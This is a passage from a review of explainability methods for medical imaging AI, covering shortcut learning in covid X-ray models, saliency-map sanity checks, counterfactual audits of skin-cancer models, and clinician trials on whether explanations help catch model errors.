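Other methods cover parts of the image and record how the model's score changes. One of them, KernelSHAP, uses Shapley values to divide this change among the regions. Gordaliza and colleagues also used Shapley values, to divide a drop in performance between scanner and labels.

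### Covid models and marks outside the lungs

Early in the pandemic, several teams reported networks that detected covid on chest X-rays almost perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) noticed that many of these teams had taken their covid images from one source and their other images from another. Any difference between the sources therefore predicted the diagnosis.

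They built a similar dataset from 408 covid images, collected from scientific publications and websites, and 112,120 images from the NIH. They built a second dataset in which the covid and non-covid images came from the same region of Spain. A network trained on either dataset had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from that dataset. When each network was tested on the other dataset, the AUROCs fell to 0.76 and 0.70. Using simpler networks didn't help, and neither did using a stricter definition of covid that required a radiologist to have seen signs of it.

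The team then made saliency maps with Expected Gradients. Some highlighted the lungs, where the disease appears. But they also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows drawn on published images, the edges of the picture and the diaphragm. As a second check, the team trained generative networks to make covid-negative X-rays look covid-positive, and the reverse. The networks changed the cloudiness of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also changed the side markers and the brightness of the borders.

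Neither result proves that the covid models used the markers, so DeGrave and colleagues tested this directly. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of covid rose for the image that received the positive image's marker and fell for the other. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the collarbone area up to the top border, where it tended to be in the covid images, also raised the predicted odds.

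Their other conclusion, that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of covid, is less certain. About half of the models' advantage over guessing disappeared on the other dataset, and they argue that some of the rest came from shortcuts that work in both datasets, such as how staff positioned the patient. They showed that networks can recognise such features in both datasets but didn't measure how much the features contributed.

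An external test would have missed any shortcut that also worked on the external data, so the explanation methods provided information here that accuracy figures could not. They were informative because the team examined many images and ran follow-up experiments. According to DeGrave, several groups that developed covid models had published only one to three saliency maps each.

### Maps that look right whatever the model has learned

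Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, showed why it is unsafe to judge a saliency map by whether it highlights something sensible, as readers usually do. They replaced a trained network's weights with random values, one layer after another, starting from the output. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal.

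Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed this test. The maps from Guided Backprop, alone or combined with Grad-CAM, hardly changed even when every weight was random. Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. The positive and negative values in its maps soon lost all correlation with the original ones, but a viewer could still make out the bird from the photograph, so the maps still looked like good explanations.

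In a second test, the team shuffled the training labels and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of them. These networks had learned no real link between pictures and labels, but their Guided Backprop maps still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

The team compares these maps with the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained model. The comparison matters for medicine because the edges in a chest X-ray outline the ribs, heart and diaphragm, so a map that only traces edges will look anatomical whether or not the network has learned any anatomy.

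The 2018 experiments used everyday photographs, handwritten digits and pictures of clothes, and the ranking of methods may not hold elsewhere. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome depends on the task. When the images contained several objects and only one determined the label, plain gradients and Guided Backprop both passed. The tests therefore provide stronger evidence against judging maps by eye than against any particular method.

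A map can also pass these tests by changing with the model's weights and still point to the wrong place. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues applied a stricter standard to chest X-rays, comparing the maps from seven methods with radiologists' markings of ten conditions. *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*, a glaucoma paper that summarizes their study, reports that Grad-CAM did better than the other methods but that all seven differed significantly from the human benchmark. It also describes a test of eight methods on X-rays of pneumonia and collapsed lungs, which ended with a warning about using such maps for high-risk decisions.

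An explanation map may not match the area a radiologist marks, either because the map misrepresents the model or because the model is using something outside the diseased area. If a network recognises a collapsed lung by the chest tube, an accurate map would highlight the tube and score badly for agreement with the radiologist. Agreement with radiologists therefore measures how well a map locates disease, not how well it explains the model.

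One way to avoid this problem is to build a model whose explanation is part of its calculation. *MedicalPatchNet* describes a network that scores small patches of a chest X-ray separately and then combines the scores, so each patch's contribution is known and doesn't have to be estimated afterwards. The network's average AUROC over ten conditions was 0.907, against 0.908 for an ordinary network. Over all 14 conditions in the dataset, the figures were 0.902 and 0.911, so it performed only slightly worse.

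### Concepts and internal features

Concept-based methods test whether a model uses a feature that the tester has named, whereas a heat map only shows a location. The best known is TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors). To find out whether a bone-age model uses hospital tags, a tester collects images with and without tags and records the activity that each produces in a late layer of the network. The activity for one image is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. The tester finds the direction in that space that leads from untagged to tagged images, then calculates whether the model's score for a class rises when an image's activity moves in that direction. If it does for most images of that class, the model probably treats the tag as evidence for the class.

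TCAV gives an answer about a whole dataset, whereas a saliency map covers one image. But it depends on a single direction representing the concept well, and DeGrave left TCAV out of his audits partly because he doubted this. The tester also has to think of the concept first.

*Concept bottleneck models* avoid the first problem by design. One network predicts a fixed list of named signs, such as "asymmetrical" or "several colours", and a simple formula turns the signs into a diagnosis. DeGrave had not seen any in clinical use by 2024.

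A *sparse autoencoder* is a way to look for features that nobody has named. It is a small extra network trained on the internal activity of the model under study. If h is the list of activity values for an image, the autoencoder computes a much longer list of features f, and then tries to rebuild h from it:

f = max(0, W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂f + b₂

Training adjusts W₁, W₂, b₁ and b₂ to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σⱼ fⱼ

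The first term penalises errors in the rebuilt activity. The second penalises every active feature, so nearly all the features are zero for any one image. Training also limits the size of the values in W₂, because otherwise it could shrink every f and enlarge W₂ to compensate, leaving the rebuilt activity unchanged. Each feature is meant to represent one thing, whereas a single unit of the original network may respond to several unrelated things.

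A developer might find that one feature is active only on dark fundus photographs. This would show that the model detects darkness, but not that darkness affects its referrals. To test that, the developer would set the feature to zero, feed the rebuilt activity back into the network and see whether the referrals changed.

Unlike TCAV, sparse autoencoders don't require the developer to suspect beforehand that the model relies on darkness. But someone has to work out what thousands of features each mean, one property may be spread over several features, and the rebuilt activity never exactly matches the original. The audits and tests of medical models by DeGrave, Adebayo and their colleagues did not use sparse autoencoders, so their results are not evidence for or against the method.

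### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The researchers in the covid study already had reason to suspect their data, but developers usually have no such warning. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanation methods help in that situation. They planted shortcuts (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, which were used to estimate bone age, they put the tag on every image of a child before puberty.

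To check which models had learned the shortcut, they then added it to images that a model had placed in another class and counted how often the model switched to the class linked to the shortcut. They classed models that switched more than 85% of the time as faulty and those that switched less than 10% as normal.

For the tag, they compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlights only the tag. Their similarity score is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones.

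| Method (hand X-rays with the tag) | Model that uses the tag | Model that ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided Backprop | 0.81 | 0.61 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model used it, but they highlighted it only somewhat less when the model ignored it. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the ideal map slightly better for the normal model (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A developer who saw the tag lit up on such a map could not tell whether the model relied on the tag.

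The opposite error occurs when the images that the developer inspects don't contain the shortcut, in this case a tag, so the maps can't highlight it. For three of the methods, the maps of faulty and normal models on untagged images looked rather different, with similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39. But a developer has no normal version of the model to compare with, and nothing in the maps pointed to a tag.

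The blurred background was the hardest to find. The saliency methods couldn't reliably detect it even when the testers knew to look for it. TCAV found the tag and the stripes when the testers named them, but it also did poorly on the blur.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, to rate from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely) whether they would recommend a model that identifies dog breeds for use. Participants who had no warning about shortcuts gave faulty models a median rating of 3 when they saw any of three kinds of explanation, and 4 when they saw no explanation. The explanations may have raised some doubt, but not enough for people to reject the models. Among participants who were warned, only those who used TCAV rejected the faulty models, with a median rating of 2. These results come from dog photographs and may not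 carry over to X-rays.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion. It proposes a different measure for comparing all types of explanation, and argues that some of them may detect unknown shortcuts.

Different conditions explain much of the apparent contradiction between the covid study and the experiments with planted shortcuts. Nearly every chest X-ray has a side marker, so the covid researchers were almost certain to inspect images that contained the shortcut. They also tested by experiment whether the highlighted marks mattered, which would have exposed the false alarms in the table. Adebayo and colleagues advise testers to use images that contain the suspected shortcut and to explain the class it is linked to. Saliency maps of well-lit photographs are therefore unlikely to reveal how a model treats dark ones.

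### Skin images altered to change the verdict

The 2022 tests did not include counterfactual images, which are images altered by a generator. Stammel and colleagues used them to imitate a new scanner. In an audit, the generator learns to change whatever the audited model responds to, so the altered image shows how the original could plausibly have differed to produce a different prediction.

*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) audited five skin-cancer models this way. Two came from phone apps, two from academic work, and one was a smaller version of the winner of a 2020 competition. The developers of several others declined to share the models' weights.

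For each model, the team trained a generator that receives a photograph and a target score, such as 0.95 for "very likely melanoma", and returns an altered photograph. Training rewards three things:

- The altered photograph gets the target score from the model.
- A second network can't tell it from a real photograph.
- The generator can turn it back into roughly the original.

Without the third requirement, the generator could simply return a picture of some other person's melanoma.

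A generator can also change things the model ignores, which would lead to false conclusions. The team tested for this by training a classifier on images without dots, then adding a red dot to every melanoma image in the generator's training data. An earlier version of the method added and removed the dot although the classifier had never learned to use it. The team's revised version did not alter the dot.

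Two dermatologists then compared pairs of images made from the same photograph, one that the model classified as benign and one as malignant. They didn't know which image was which or which model had classified them. They wrote down every difference they saw, first in their own words and later with the help of a list built from those words. The comparison covered 100 dermoscopic images and 92 ordinary photographs for each model.

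For all five models, the most common difference was in how dark the lesion was, which dermatologists also consider. Most models also responded to the number of colours in the lesion, another accepted warning sign. But the dermatologists noted differences in the surrounding skin too, including hair, brown spots, skin grooves and how pink the skin was. The pink tint often covered the whole image evenly, as a change of lighting or white balance would. The dermatologists noted the tint in 42% of the dermoscopic pairs for the competition-style model.

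The team confirmed this by shifting the colour of all 20,260 dermoscopic images by a visible but plausible amount and scoring them again. DeepDerm, an academic model, scored pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, a phone app, scored them as more malignant. The largest average change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score. At a threshold of 0.5, a fall of that size would lower a melanoma's score from 0.60 to 0.43, and the model would classify it as benign. A warm lamp could therefore cause DeepDerm to miss cancers and Scanoma to raise false alarms.

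Darker skin around the lesion was the second most common difference in ordinary photographs, and it pushed predictions towards malignant. Sometimes only an area in shadow became darker. The effect was strongest in the competition-style model, which was trained only on images of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues can't tell whether the models respond to skin tone, lighting or both, because a generator can change the two together. Either would be harmful. Cameras are often designed to show light skin correctly, so even a model that responded only to lighting could produce different predictions for patients with dark skin.

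The team first made saliency maps with Expected Gradients, KernelSHAP and Grad-CAM. The maps showed only that the model might be using the lesion, and not every method showed this. Counterfactual images of the same lesions suggested that the model responded to several colours, redness, darker pigment and a blue-white haze.

This is also some evidence against the pessimistic conclusion drawn from the 2022 tests, since nobody had told the dermatologists to look for lighting. But the method covers only changes that are common in the generator's training images and that people can see and describe. The team also kept only photographs for which the generators had produced convincing pairs for all five models, and those photographs may not be typical. Training a single generator took between a week and a month on one graphics processor.

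### Edited chest X-rays in 2026

Newer work has made counterfactual images easier to produce. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) combined two existing image generators, without retraining either, to add a disease to a chest X-ray from a written instruction. A radiologist and a trainee judged 93% of 800 edited images realistic. For six of eight conditions, the tool added the requested disease in 89% to 99% of cases. The team dropped the other two conditions from the rest of the study.

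They then added one disease at a time to X-rays without findings and ran four existing models on them, including two foundation models. In every model, adding one disease changed the scores for all the others. For example, adding fluid in the lungs changed the score for hernia. In Ark+, one of the foundation models, adding a lung mass raised the image's ranking for every other condition by 20 to 58 percentile points. The models seem to have learned that people with one disease on their X-ray tend to have others. That is true in a hospital, but it doesn't show that a particular patient has a hernia.

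Some of the effect may come from the tool. For most conditions, it made an unrequested enlargement of the heart in 35% to 50% of the images, and a model that reports an enlarged heart in those images is correct. Both foundation models also tended to report fluid in the lungs whatever condition the tool had added, which could partly be a response to the editing. But an enlarged heart wouldn't explain a higher score for hernia.

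Cooke and colleagues also examined saliency maps. When one of the models gave a higher score for a disease that the tool hadn't added, its map highlighted the disease that the tool had added. The map worked well here because the shortcut had a definite location and the researchers knew where it was. This study and Stammel and colleagues' scanner experiment mark a change from looking at maps of existing images to altering the images and measuring the model's response.

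### Why a heat map can't show the light

The covid markers also differ from the skin colours in size, since a marker occupies a small part of the picture while a colour cast or a dim lamp affects every pixel. A simple model shows why a shortcut that affects every pixel disappears from a heat map.

The model takes a fundus photograph of 299 by 299 pixels (89,401 in all), each with a brightness from 0 to 1. Its score depends on the average brightness of the picture and the contrast between a 50-pixel haemorrhage and its surroundings. Brightening every pixel by 0.1 raises the score by 0.2, while darkening the haemorrhage by 0.1 raises it by 0.05. Brightening the whole picture therefore has four times the effect of darkening the haemorrhage by the same amount.

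The gradient divides each effect among the pixels that produce it:

brightness: (0.2 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 89,401 ≈ 0.00002 per pixel

haemorrhage: (0.05 ÷ 0.1) ÷ 50 = 0.01 per pixel

On the map, the haemorrhage is about 450 times as strong as the background. A viewer would see a bright spot exactly there and conclude that the model relies on the lesion, as a doctor would hope, even though the room lamp affects the score more.

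More elaborate maps also make it hard to see that a model relies on average brightness. Integrated gradients multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's difference from a blank image. If the blank image is black and the model uses only average brightness, the map is a faint copy of the photograph. Covering a patch of 16 by 16 pixels hardly changes the average, because the patch is only 0.3% of the picture. In Grad-CAM, a pattern that is equally active everywhere raises every cell of the heatmap by the same amount.

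A counterfactual test can measure how a change to an image affects the model's score without assigning the effect to a particular part of the image. For example, a tester might brighten the whole image by 0.1, run the model again and see the score rise by 0.2. This needs no access to the model's weights, so a hospital or regulator could do it with a locked product, as long as the product reports a score and not just "refer" or "do not refer".

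Bad lighting sometimes affects only part of an image, as when stray light washes out one side of the retina. A heat map could show that a model responds to the washed-out area, but it would be much less useful for an evenly dark image.

### What this offers a badly lit clinic

Before release, a developer could take photographs with known diagnoses, vary their brightness and colour, and plot the model's score against the change. A steep curve would show that the model depends on the light. The developer could then retrain the model, or state in the instructions how bright the photographs must be.

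A flat curve is weaker evidence, because a network trained on artificial changes of brightness can pass such a test and still do badly on real images, as Stammel and colleagues' scanner experiment suggested. A model whose output doesn't depend on brightness at all can also miss a haemorrhage because clipping has removed it from the image. No explanation method can recover the lost haemorrhage. The model would give the healthy-looking image a low score, and an accurate explanation would show that it found nothing.

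Explanations could also tell staff what to change after the quality check rejects a photograph. Darkening the room and waiting may help with a dark picture, but not with an out-of-focus one. A heat map could mark glare on one side of a picture. If the whole picture is dark, a short message is better, and a program can produce it by measuring the picture's brightness.

A quality check built like a concept bottleneck model would supply such messages automatically, because it first identifies the fault and then accepts or rejects the picture. Researchers have already studied how to explain quality scores. For example, *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging* points out that methods that run the model many times take much longer than those that need a single gradient. This difference matters in a busy clinic, since KernelSHAP took DeGrave and colleagues about an hour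 per image.

Such messages also carry a risk, because a nurse who learns that a picture is too dark may brighten it on the computer instead of taking another. Some of the Thai nurses tried to edit rejected pictures. The message would therefore have to include a request for a new photograph. Only someone in the room can find out why the picture is dark, so the message couldn't include the cause.

The same limit applies to the test before release. For small changes, the effect of a new clinic's light on the score is roughly

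change in score ≈ sensitivity to brightness × change in brightness

In the simple model above, the sensitivity is 2. If photographs at a new clinic are 0.1 darker than the training images, scores fall by about 0.2, and a patient who would have scored 0.45 gets 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, the clinic doesn't refer that patient. Interpretability methods can reveal the sensitivity but not the difference in brightness, which depends on the clinic's windows, lamps and camera. To find that difference, someone has to measure the light at the clinic or collect photographs staff took on ordinary working days.

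## Whether explanations help clinicians catch a model's errors

A developer can spend weeks testing a model on thousands of images before release, while a clinician may have only a few minutes to decide whether to accept its result for one patient. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* draws a similar distinction between engineers, who use explanations to find faults in a model, and clinicians, who want to know whether its output makes clinical sense. One of its examples is a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. A developer who discovers this can remove the variable, but a doctor who sees "priest's visit" next to a patient's high risk score still has to work out whether that patient is dying.

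Regulators have hoped that explanations would protect patients when a model makes an error. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, FDA guidance asks developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible so that clinicians can review it. Researchers can test whether this works by showing clinicians predictions, some of them wrong, with and without explanations.

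### Predictions from deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports such an experiment with 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read online descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, in which the lungs suddenly stop working properly. Each description included symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. They then judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a lasting narrowing of the airways) was the cause.

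Participants diagnosed the first two cases without AI, with a baseline accuracy of 73.0%. For the next six, they saw a model's predictions, and a random half of the participants also saw heat maps. The predictions came from an ordinary model in three of these cases and from models the researchers had deliberately biased in the other three. The trial's registration, ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *Human Algorithm Interactions for Acute Respiratory Failure Diagnosis*, lists one biased model for each diagnosis. The biased pneumonia model gave a high score to patients aged 80 or over, and its heat maps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density.

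| Source of predictions | Change from baseline, no heat map | Change from baseline, with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

Three cases with three diagnoses each required nine judgements, so the biased predictions led to about one extra mistake per participant. The Hospitalist reports that the loss was mainly in specificity.

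The heat maps recovered 2.3 percentage points of the accuracy lost to biased predictions, with a confidence interval from −2.7 to 7.2. They may therefore have done slight harm or recovered almost two thirds of the loss, so the experiment doesn't prove that they are useless against biased predictions. But the test was meant to be easy. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had chosen explanations it considered obvious, in which the model focused entirely on areas unrelated to the disease. Participants scored about 64% with the heat maps. If they had recognised and ignored every biased prediction, they would have scored about 73%, as they did without AI.

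To benefit from such a map, a clinician has to notice that the bright area lies outside the lungs, realise that the model is not using signs of pneumonia, disregard its score and make the diagnosis unaided. The accuracy figures don't show which of these steps failed. The participants were also fairly young (median age 34), and they were answering a web survey, so their mistakes could not harm a patient. Radiologists, who read X-rays all day, might have made better use of the maps.

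### Why average accuracy can mislead

If Jabbour and colleagues had tested only the ordinary model, the heat maps would have looked mildly helpful. Average accuracy mixes two kinds of behaviour, which are following the model when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. For a diagnosis with two possible answers,

accuracy = (1 − w) × F + w × R

where w is the share of patients for whom the model is wrong, F is the share of correct advice that clinicians follow, and R is the share of wrong advice that they reject.

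In an invented example, explanations make clinicians more willing to accept whatever the model suggests. The share of correct suggestions they accept rises from 80% to 90%, and the share of wrong suggestions they reject falls from 60% to 30%. The model is wrong for 10 of every 100 patients at the hospital that tested it, and for 40 of every 100 at a badly lit clinic.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
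|---|---|---|
| Correct advice followed | 80% | 90% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 60% | 30% |
| Correct diagnoses per 100 patients, test hospital | 78 | 84 |
| Correct diagnoses per 100 patients, badly lit clinic | 72 | 66 |

At the test hospital, the explanations appear to succeed, although clinicians now accept seven of the model's ten errors instead of four. At the badly lit clinic, the same change in behaviour leads to six fewer correct diagnoses per 100 patients. With these figures, explanations improve accuracy only when the model is wrong about fewer than a quarter of patients. A study that reports only average accuracy on good images can't show this, so researchers need to report F and R separately.

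Some newer work looks at wrong advice separately. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a randomised simulation with a voice-based assistant instead of an image model, was designed to record how often physicians' diagnoses matched the assistant's incorrect suggestions. Its designers expected the assistant to both improve accuracy and increase this kind of error.

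In the interview study *Healthcare Professionals' Perceptions of AI-Assisted Clinical Decision-Making in Jordan*, 17 of 22 participants raised the danger of AI giving wrong answers with apparent certainty. One surgeon thought a junior doctor might not feel able to question such an answer.

### Dermatologists and melanoma

Heat maps leave the clinician to guess why an area matters. Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024), in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, tried to give reasons that a dermatologist could check. They trained a network on 3,611 dermoscopic images in which 14 dermatologists had marked recognised signs, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a lesion. The system, a concept bottleneck model, diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two signs of it, then lists the signs in words and outlines where it found them.

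The team asked 116 clinicians to tell melanomas from ordinary moles, first without help, then with the system's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis and its explanation. Their average balanced accuracy was 66.2% in the first phase, 72.3% in the second and 73.2% in the third. The diagnosis alone clearly improved accuracy, but the further 0.9 points from the explanation could easily be due to chance (p = 0.34).

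The explanations made the clinicians agree with the system more often, in 79.5% of cases instead of 77.1%. When the system was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, whereas explanations that helped clinicians catch errors would have lowered it. This second increase wasn't statistically significant (the confidence interval runs from −1.2 to 10.9 percentage points).

We can also use the published figures to estimate F, the share of correct advice that clinicians followed. The system's balanced accuracy on its test images was 81%. If it was wrong on about 19% of the images the clinicians saw, they followed about 80% of its correct advice without explanations and 82% with them. On this estimate, the explanations made clinicians slightly more likely to accept both correct and incorrect advice. The small gain in accuracy would then come mainly from the system being right most of the time.

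Chanda and colleagues emphasise that explanations raised clinicians' trust in the system by 17.5% and confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. These figures seem to be averages of the percentage change for each image, which can exaggerate an increase. If one trust score doubles from 4 to 8 and another halves from 8 to 4, the average change is +25%, although the average score stays at 6. The average scores in the study rose much less, from about 6.7 to 7.0 for trust and from about 7.5 to 7.8 for confidence.

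Even a large rise in trust would help patients only if clinicians trusted correct predictions more than wrong ones. In the third phase, clinicians also saw how certain the system was about each prediction, which flagged the less reliable ones. Yet their average trust score was almost the same for confident predictions (6.95) and uncertain ones (6.96). Trust depended far more on whether clinicians already agreed with the diagnosis, averaging 7.55 when they did and 4.80 when they did not.

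*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) reported a better result from a later experiment with an improved version of the system, which showed only its most confident explanation instead of all of them. In this experiment, 76 dermatologists each diagnosed 16 images while an eye tracker recorded where they looked. Their accuracy was 79.9% with the system's diagnosis alone and 82.7% with the explanation added (p = 0.013). The gain of 2.8 points is a little under half an extra correct diagnosis per 16 images.

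The explanations may not account for all of the gain. The dermatologists saw the same images in both phases, always with the explanations second, and no comparison group saw the images twice without explanations. A second look alone might have improved their diagnoses. Chanda and colleagues think this is unlikely to have mattered much, because studies of radiologic images suggest that physicians remember few of the images they have seen. The gain was also not significant among the 25 dermatologists who used the more precise eye tracker, though that group was small.

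It is harder to tell whether the dermatologists rejected more wrong advice. The system's balanced accuracy on its own test set was 86.5%, so each dermatologist probably saw only about two wrong predictions. The researchers found no significant difference between the phases for these cases, but they report this among the eye-movement results, so it may not refer to the diagnoses. Where eye-tracking data were available, dermatologists disagreed with the system in 109 of 753 cases without explanations and in 95 with them. Disagreement therefore fell by 1.9 percentage points, which is less than accuracy rose. This is only weak evidence that dermatologists became slightly better at rejecting errors, because the two figures come from different subsets of participants and the gap between them is well within the range of chance.

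Eye tracking showed that dermatologists looked harder when they disagreed with the system. Without explanations, they fixed their eyes on an average of 19.6 points when they disagreed and 14.2 when they agreed. With explanations, the averages were 22.7 and 16.7. Disagreement may therefore lead clinicians to examine a case more closely, but they have less reason to look again once they have accepted a wrong diagnosis.

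The two studies also differ on who benefits. In the first, clinicians with more dermoscopy experience gained slightly more from the explanations, and those who rarely used dermoscopy had the largest decline. In the second, the gain was unrelated to years of experience as a dermatologist. If the first result holds, explanations would be least useful to clinicians with little dermoscopy experience, who most need help.

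### The case for validation without explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) call explanations of single decisions a false hope and want developers to validate their models rigorously instead. They doubt heat maps partly on technical grounds and partly because of how people interpret them. Suppose a map highlights the lower left of a mole, and the dermatologist finds a suspicious streak there. The model may have used a pen mark beside the streak, but the dermatologist would naturally conclude that it used the streak. Chanda and colleagues (2024) describe this problem, drawing on an argument by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin. In such cases, the map can make a badly founded prediction more convincing, because the clinician supplies a good reason that the model never used.

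Others argue that a reliable record is enough. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, calls this position reliabilism and attributes it to London and to Durán and Jongsma. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly how they work, because trials have shown that patients benefit. On this view, it would be inconsistent to demand more of a model. In Undark's *Unpacking the Black Box in Artificial Intelligence for Medicine*, the MIT computer scientist Regina Barzilay similarly points out that clinicians use MRI without understanding how it works. In the same article, the Harvard physician Isaac Kohane worries less about unexplained models than about how little anyone knows about their error rates over time.

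Validation also has a practical advantage over explanations in retinal screening. Systems like IDx-DR are used in practices where nobody is qualified to read a fundus photograph, and most of the Thai nurses said they couldn't judge the severity of retinopathy. Someone who can't grade the photograph can't reliably tell whether a highlighted spot is a haemorrhage, so an explanation would do little to protect patients there. A trial counts the system's errors directly, so it doesn't depend on that skill. Recent advice to clinicians also emphasises this kind of evidence. *From Algorithm to Bedside* lists seven questions to ask about a clinical AI tool, including whether researchers have studied similar patients and what happens when the model is wrong, but none about explanations of individual predictions.

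Jabbour and colleagues' results support the sceptics on heat maps, but they don't show that validation is sufficient. Their ordinary model improved clinicians' accuracy even without an explanation, as a reliabilist would expect. Their biased models would probably have failed a thorough validation before any clinician saw them.

### The case against relying on a track record

The comparison with drugs is imperfect because a pill contains the same substance in every hospital, whereas a model's input changes with the camera, the staff and the room. Grote argues that claims about a model's performance carry over to new places less well than drug trial results do. In the Scottish breast-screening service, for example, the new threshold, set on local data, worked until an upgrade to the X-ray software changed the images. Attempts to fix a model may not carry over either. MIT's *Study reveals why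 AI models that analyze medical images can be biased* reports that retraining could make models fairer to different groups of patients, but worked best on patients like those in the training data, such as patients from the same hospital.

This is a strong objection to trusting a single validation, but hospitals could repeat the validation on their own patients. The objection is most serious for a small clinic that has too few patients to do this, or no specialists to provide a reference standard. The clinician there may be the only person who can notice that the model is wrong, and an explanation might not help them. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, participants had to recognise that a model was using the wrong feature, and the heat maps didn't clearly help them. A clinician at an unfamiliar site may face a similar task.

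Some critics of heat maps, including Rudin, want models that are interpretable by design. If a concept bottleneck model reports grey patterns in a mole, for example, a dermatologist can look for them and reject the diagnosis if there are none. Grote doubts that very simple models are feasible for clinical use but is more hopeful about deep networks with some interpretable parts. His example is a mammography network by Barnett and colleagues that imitates how radiologists reason from earlier cases.

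The two melanoma experiments are the closest test of this idea among the studies discussed here, because the system bases its explanations on named signs. They aren't a pure test, since the system used Grad-CAM to locate those signs. Accuracy did not improve significantly in the 2024 experiment and improved modestly in the 2025 one. Jabbour and colleagues' findings are less relevant to interpretable models, because their participants saw only heat maps.

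Chen, Gomez and colleagues (2022) argue in *Explainable medical imaging AI needs human-centered design* that developers need not choose between validation and transparency, since they can provide both. They also argue that transparency depends on the user as well as the model, so an explanation clear to an engineer may mean nothing to a nurse. They reviewed 68 papers on transparent models for medical images, published from 2012 to 2021, and found only three that included tests with the model's intended users. The other papers could show at most that their methods produced explanations, but not whether those explanations improved anyone's decisions.

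### Errors that come from bad light

Few of these studies used model errors caused by poor light or another change in how the image was captured. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, the published example of bias depended on the patient's age. In the melanoma experiments, the errors were those the system happened to make on dermoscopic images. None of these experiments compared the same lesion in good and bad light.

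Errors caused by lighting may be harder to spot from an explanation than those Jabbour and colleagues created. In their pneumonia example, the highlighted bones were visibly outside the lungs. If a warm lamp makes a melanoma look harmless to a skin model, the heat map may still highlight the mole, just as it would for a correct prediction. A model that lists signs might list only one colour, and a dermatologist checking the same photograph may also see only one. The explanation would match the photograph because the lamp had affected both.

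Unlike participants in an online experiment, a clinician in the room can see the lamp and look at the skin itself instead of a photograph. The clinician might therefore catch an error that nobody could catch on a screen, with or without an explanation. This is less likely with a fundus photograph, because the nurse can see that the room is bright but can't see the retina without the camera.

To test this directly, researchers could photograph the same lesions in good and poor light and select some for which the light changes the model's diagnosis. They would then randomly assign clinicians to see the prediction alone, the prediction with an explanation, or the prediction with a warning about the photograph's quality, and record F and R for each group. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 65% to 55% in the share of wrong advice that clinicians follow, they would need about 370 judgements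 of wrong predictions per group, and more if the same clinicians judged many images. With a model that is wrong 19% of the time, that means nearly 2,000 judgements per group. Choosing more images that the model gets wrong would reduce this total. Jabbour and colleagues increased the share of wrong predictions by using biased models for half of their AI-assisted cases.

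## Tests of ways to narrow the gap

### Taking a better photograph

Staff can fix a bad photograph most easily while the patient is still in front of the camera. They can darken the room, widen the pupil with drops or take another photograph. The evidence is strongest for drops, which cut the share of patients with an ungradable eye by almost two thirds in the before-and-after comparison of 700 people. The dark rooms in Punjab probably helped too, although the team there made other improvements at the same time.

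Nderitu, Nunez do Rio and colleagues (2021), in *Deep learning for gradability classification of handheld, non-mydriatic retinal images*, cite similar figures for handheld cameras, with 70% to 76% of photographs readable without drops and 90% with them. But they don't consider drops practical for home screening, such as the Indian house-to-house survey that supplied their photographs.

Training the staff didn't solve the problem in that survey. Every field worker had practised on at least ten pictures under observation and then received another week of intensive training from the camera's maker, but an ophthalmologist still judged 25.3% of the sampled photographs unreadable. The survey had no untrained group, so how much the training helped is unknown. Nderitu and colleagues also cite an estimate that technical failures cause 60% to 70% of unreadable photographs. If that is right, perfect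 technique would still leave 30% to 40% of them, mostly from eyes with cataracts or very small pupils.

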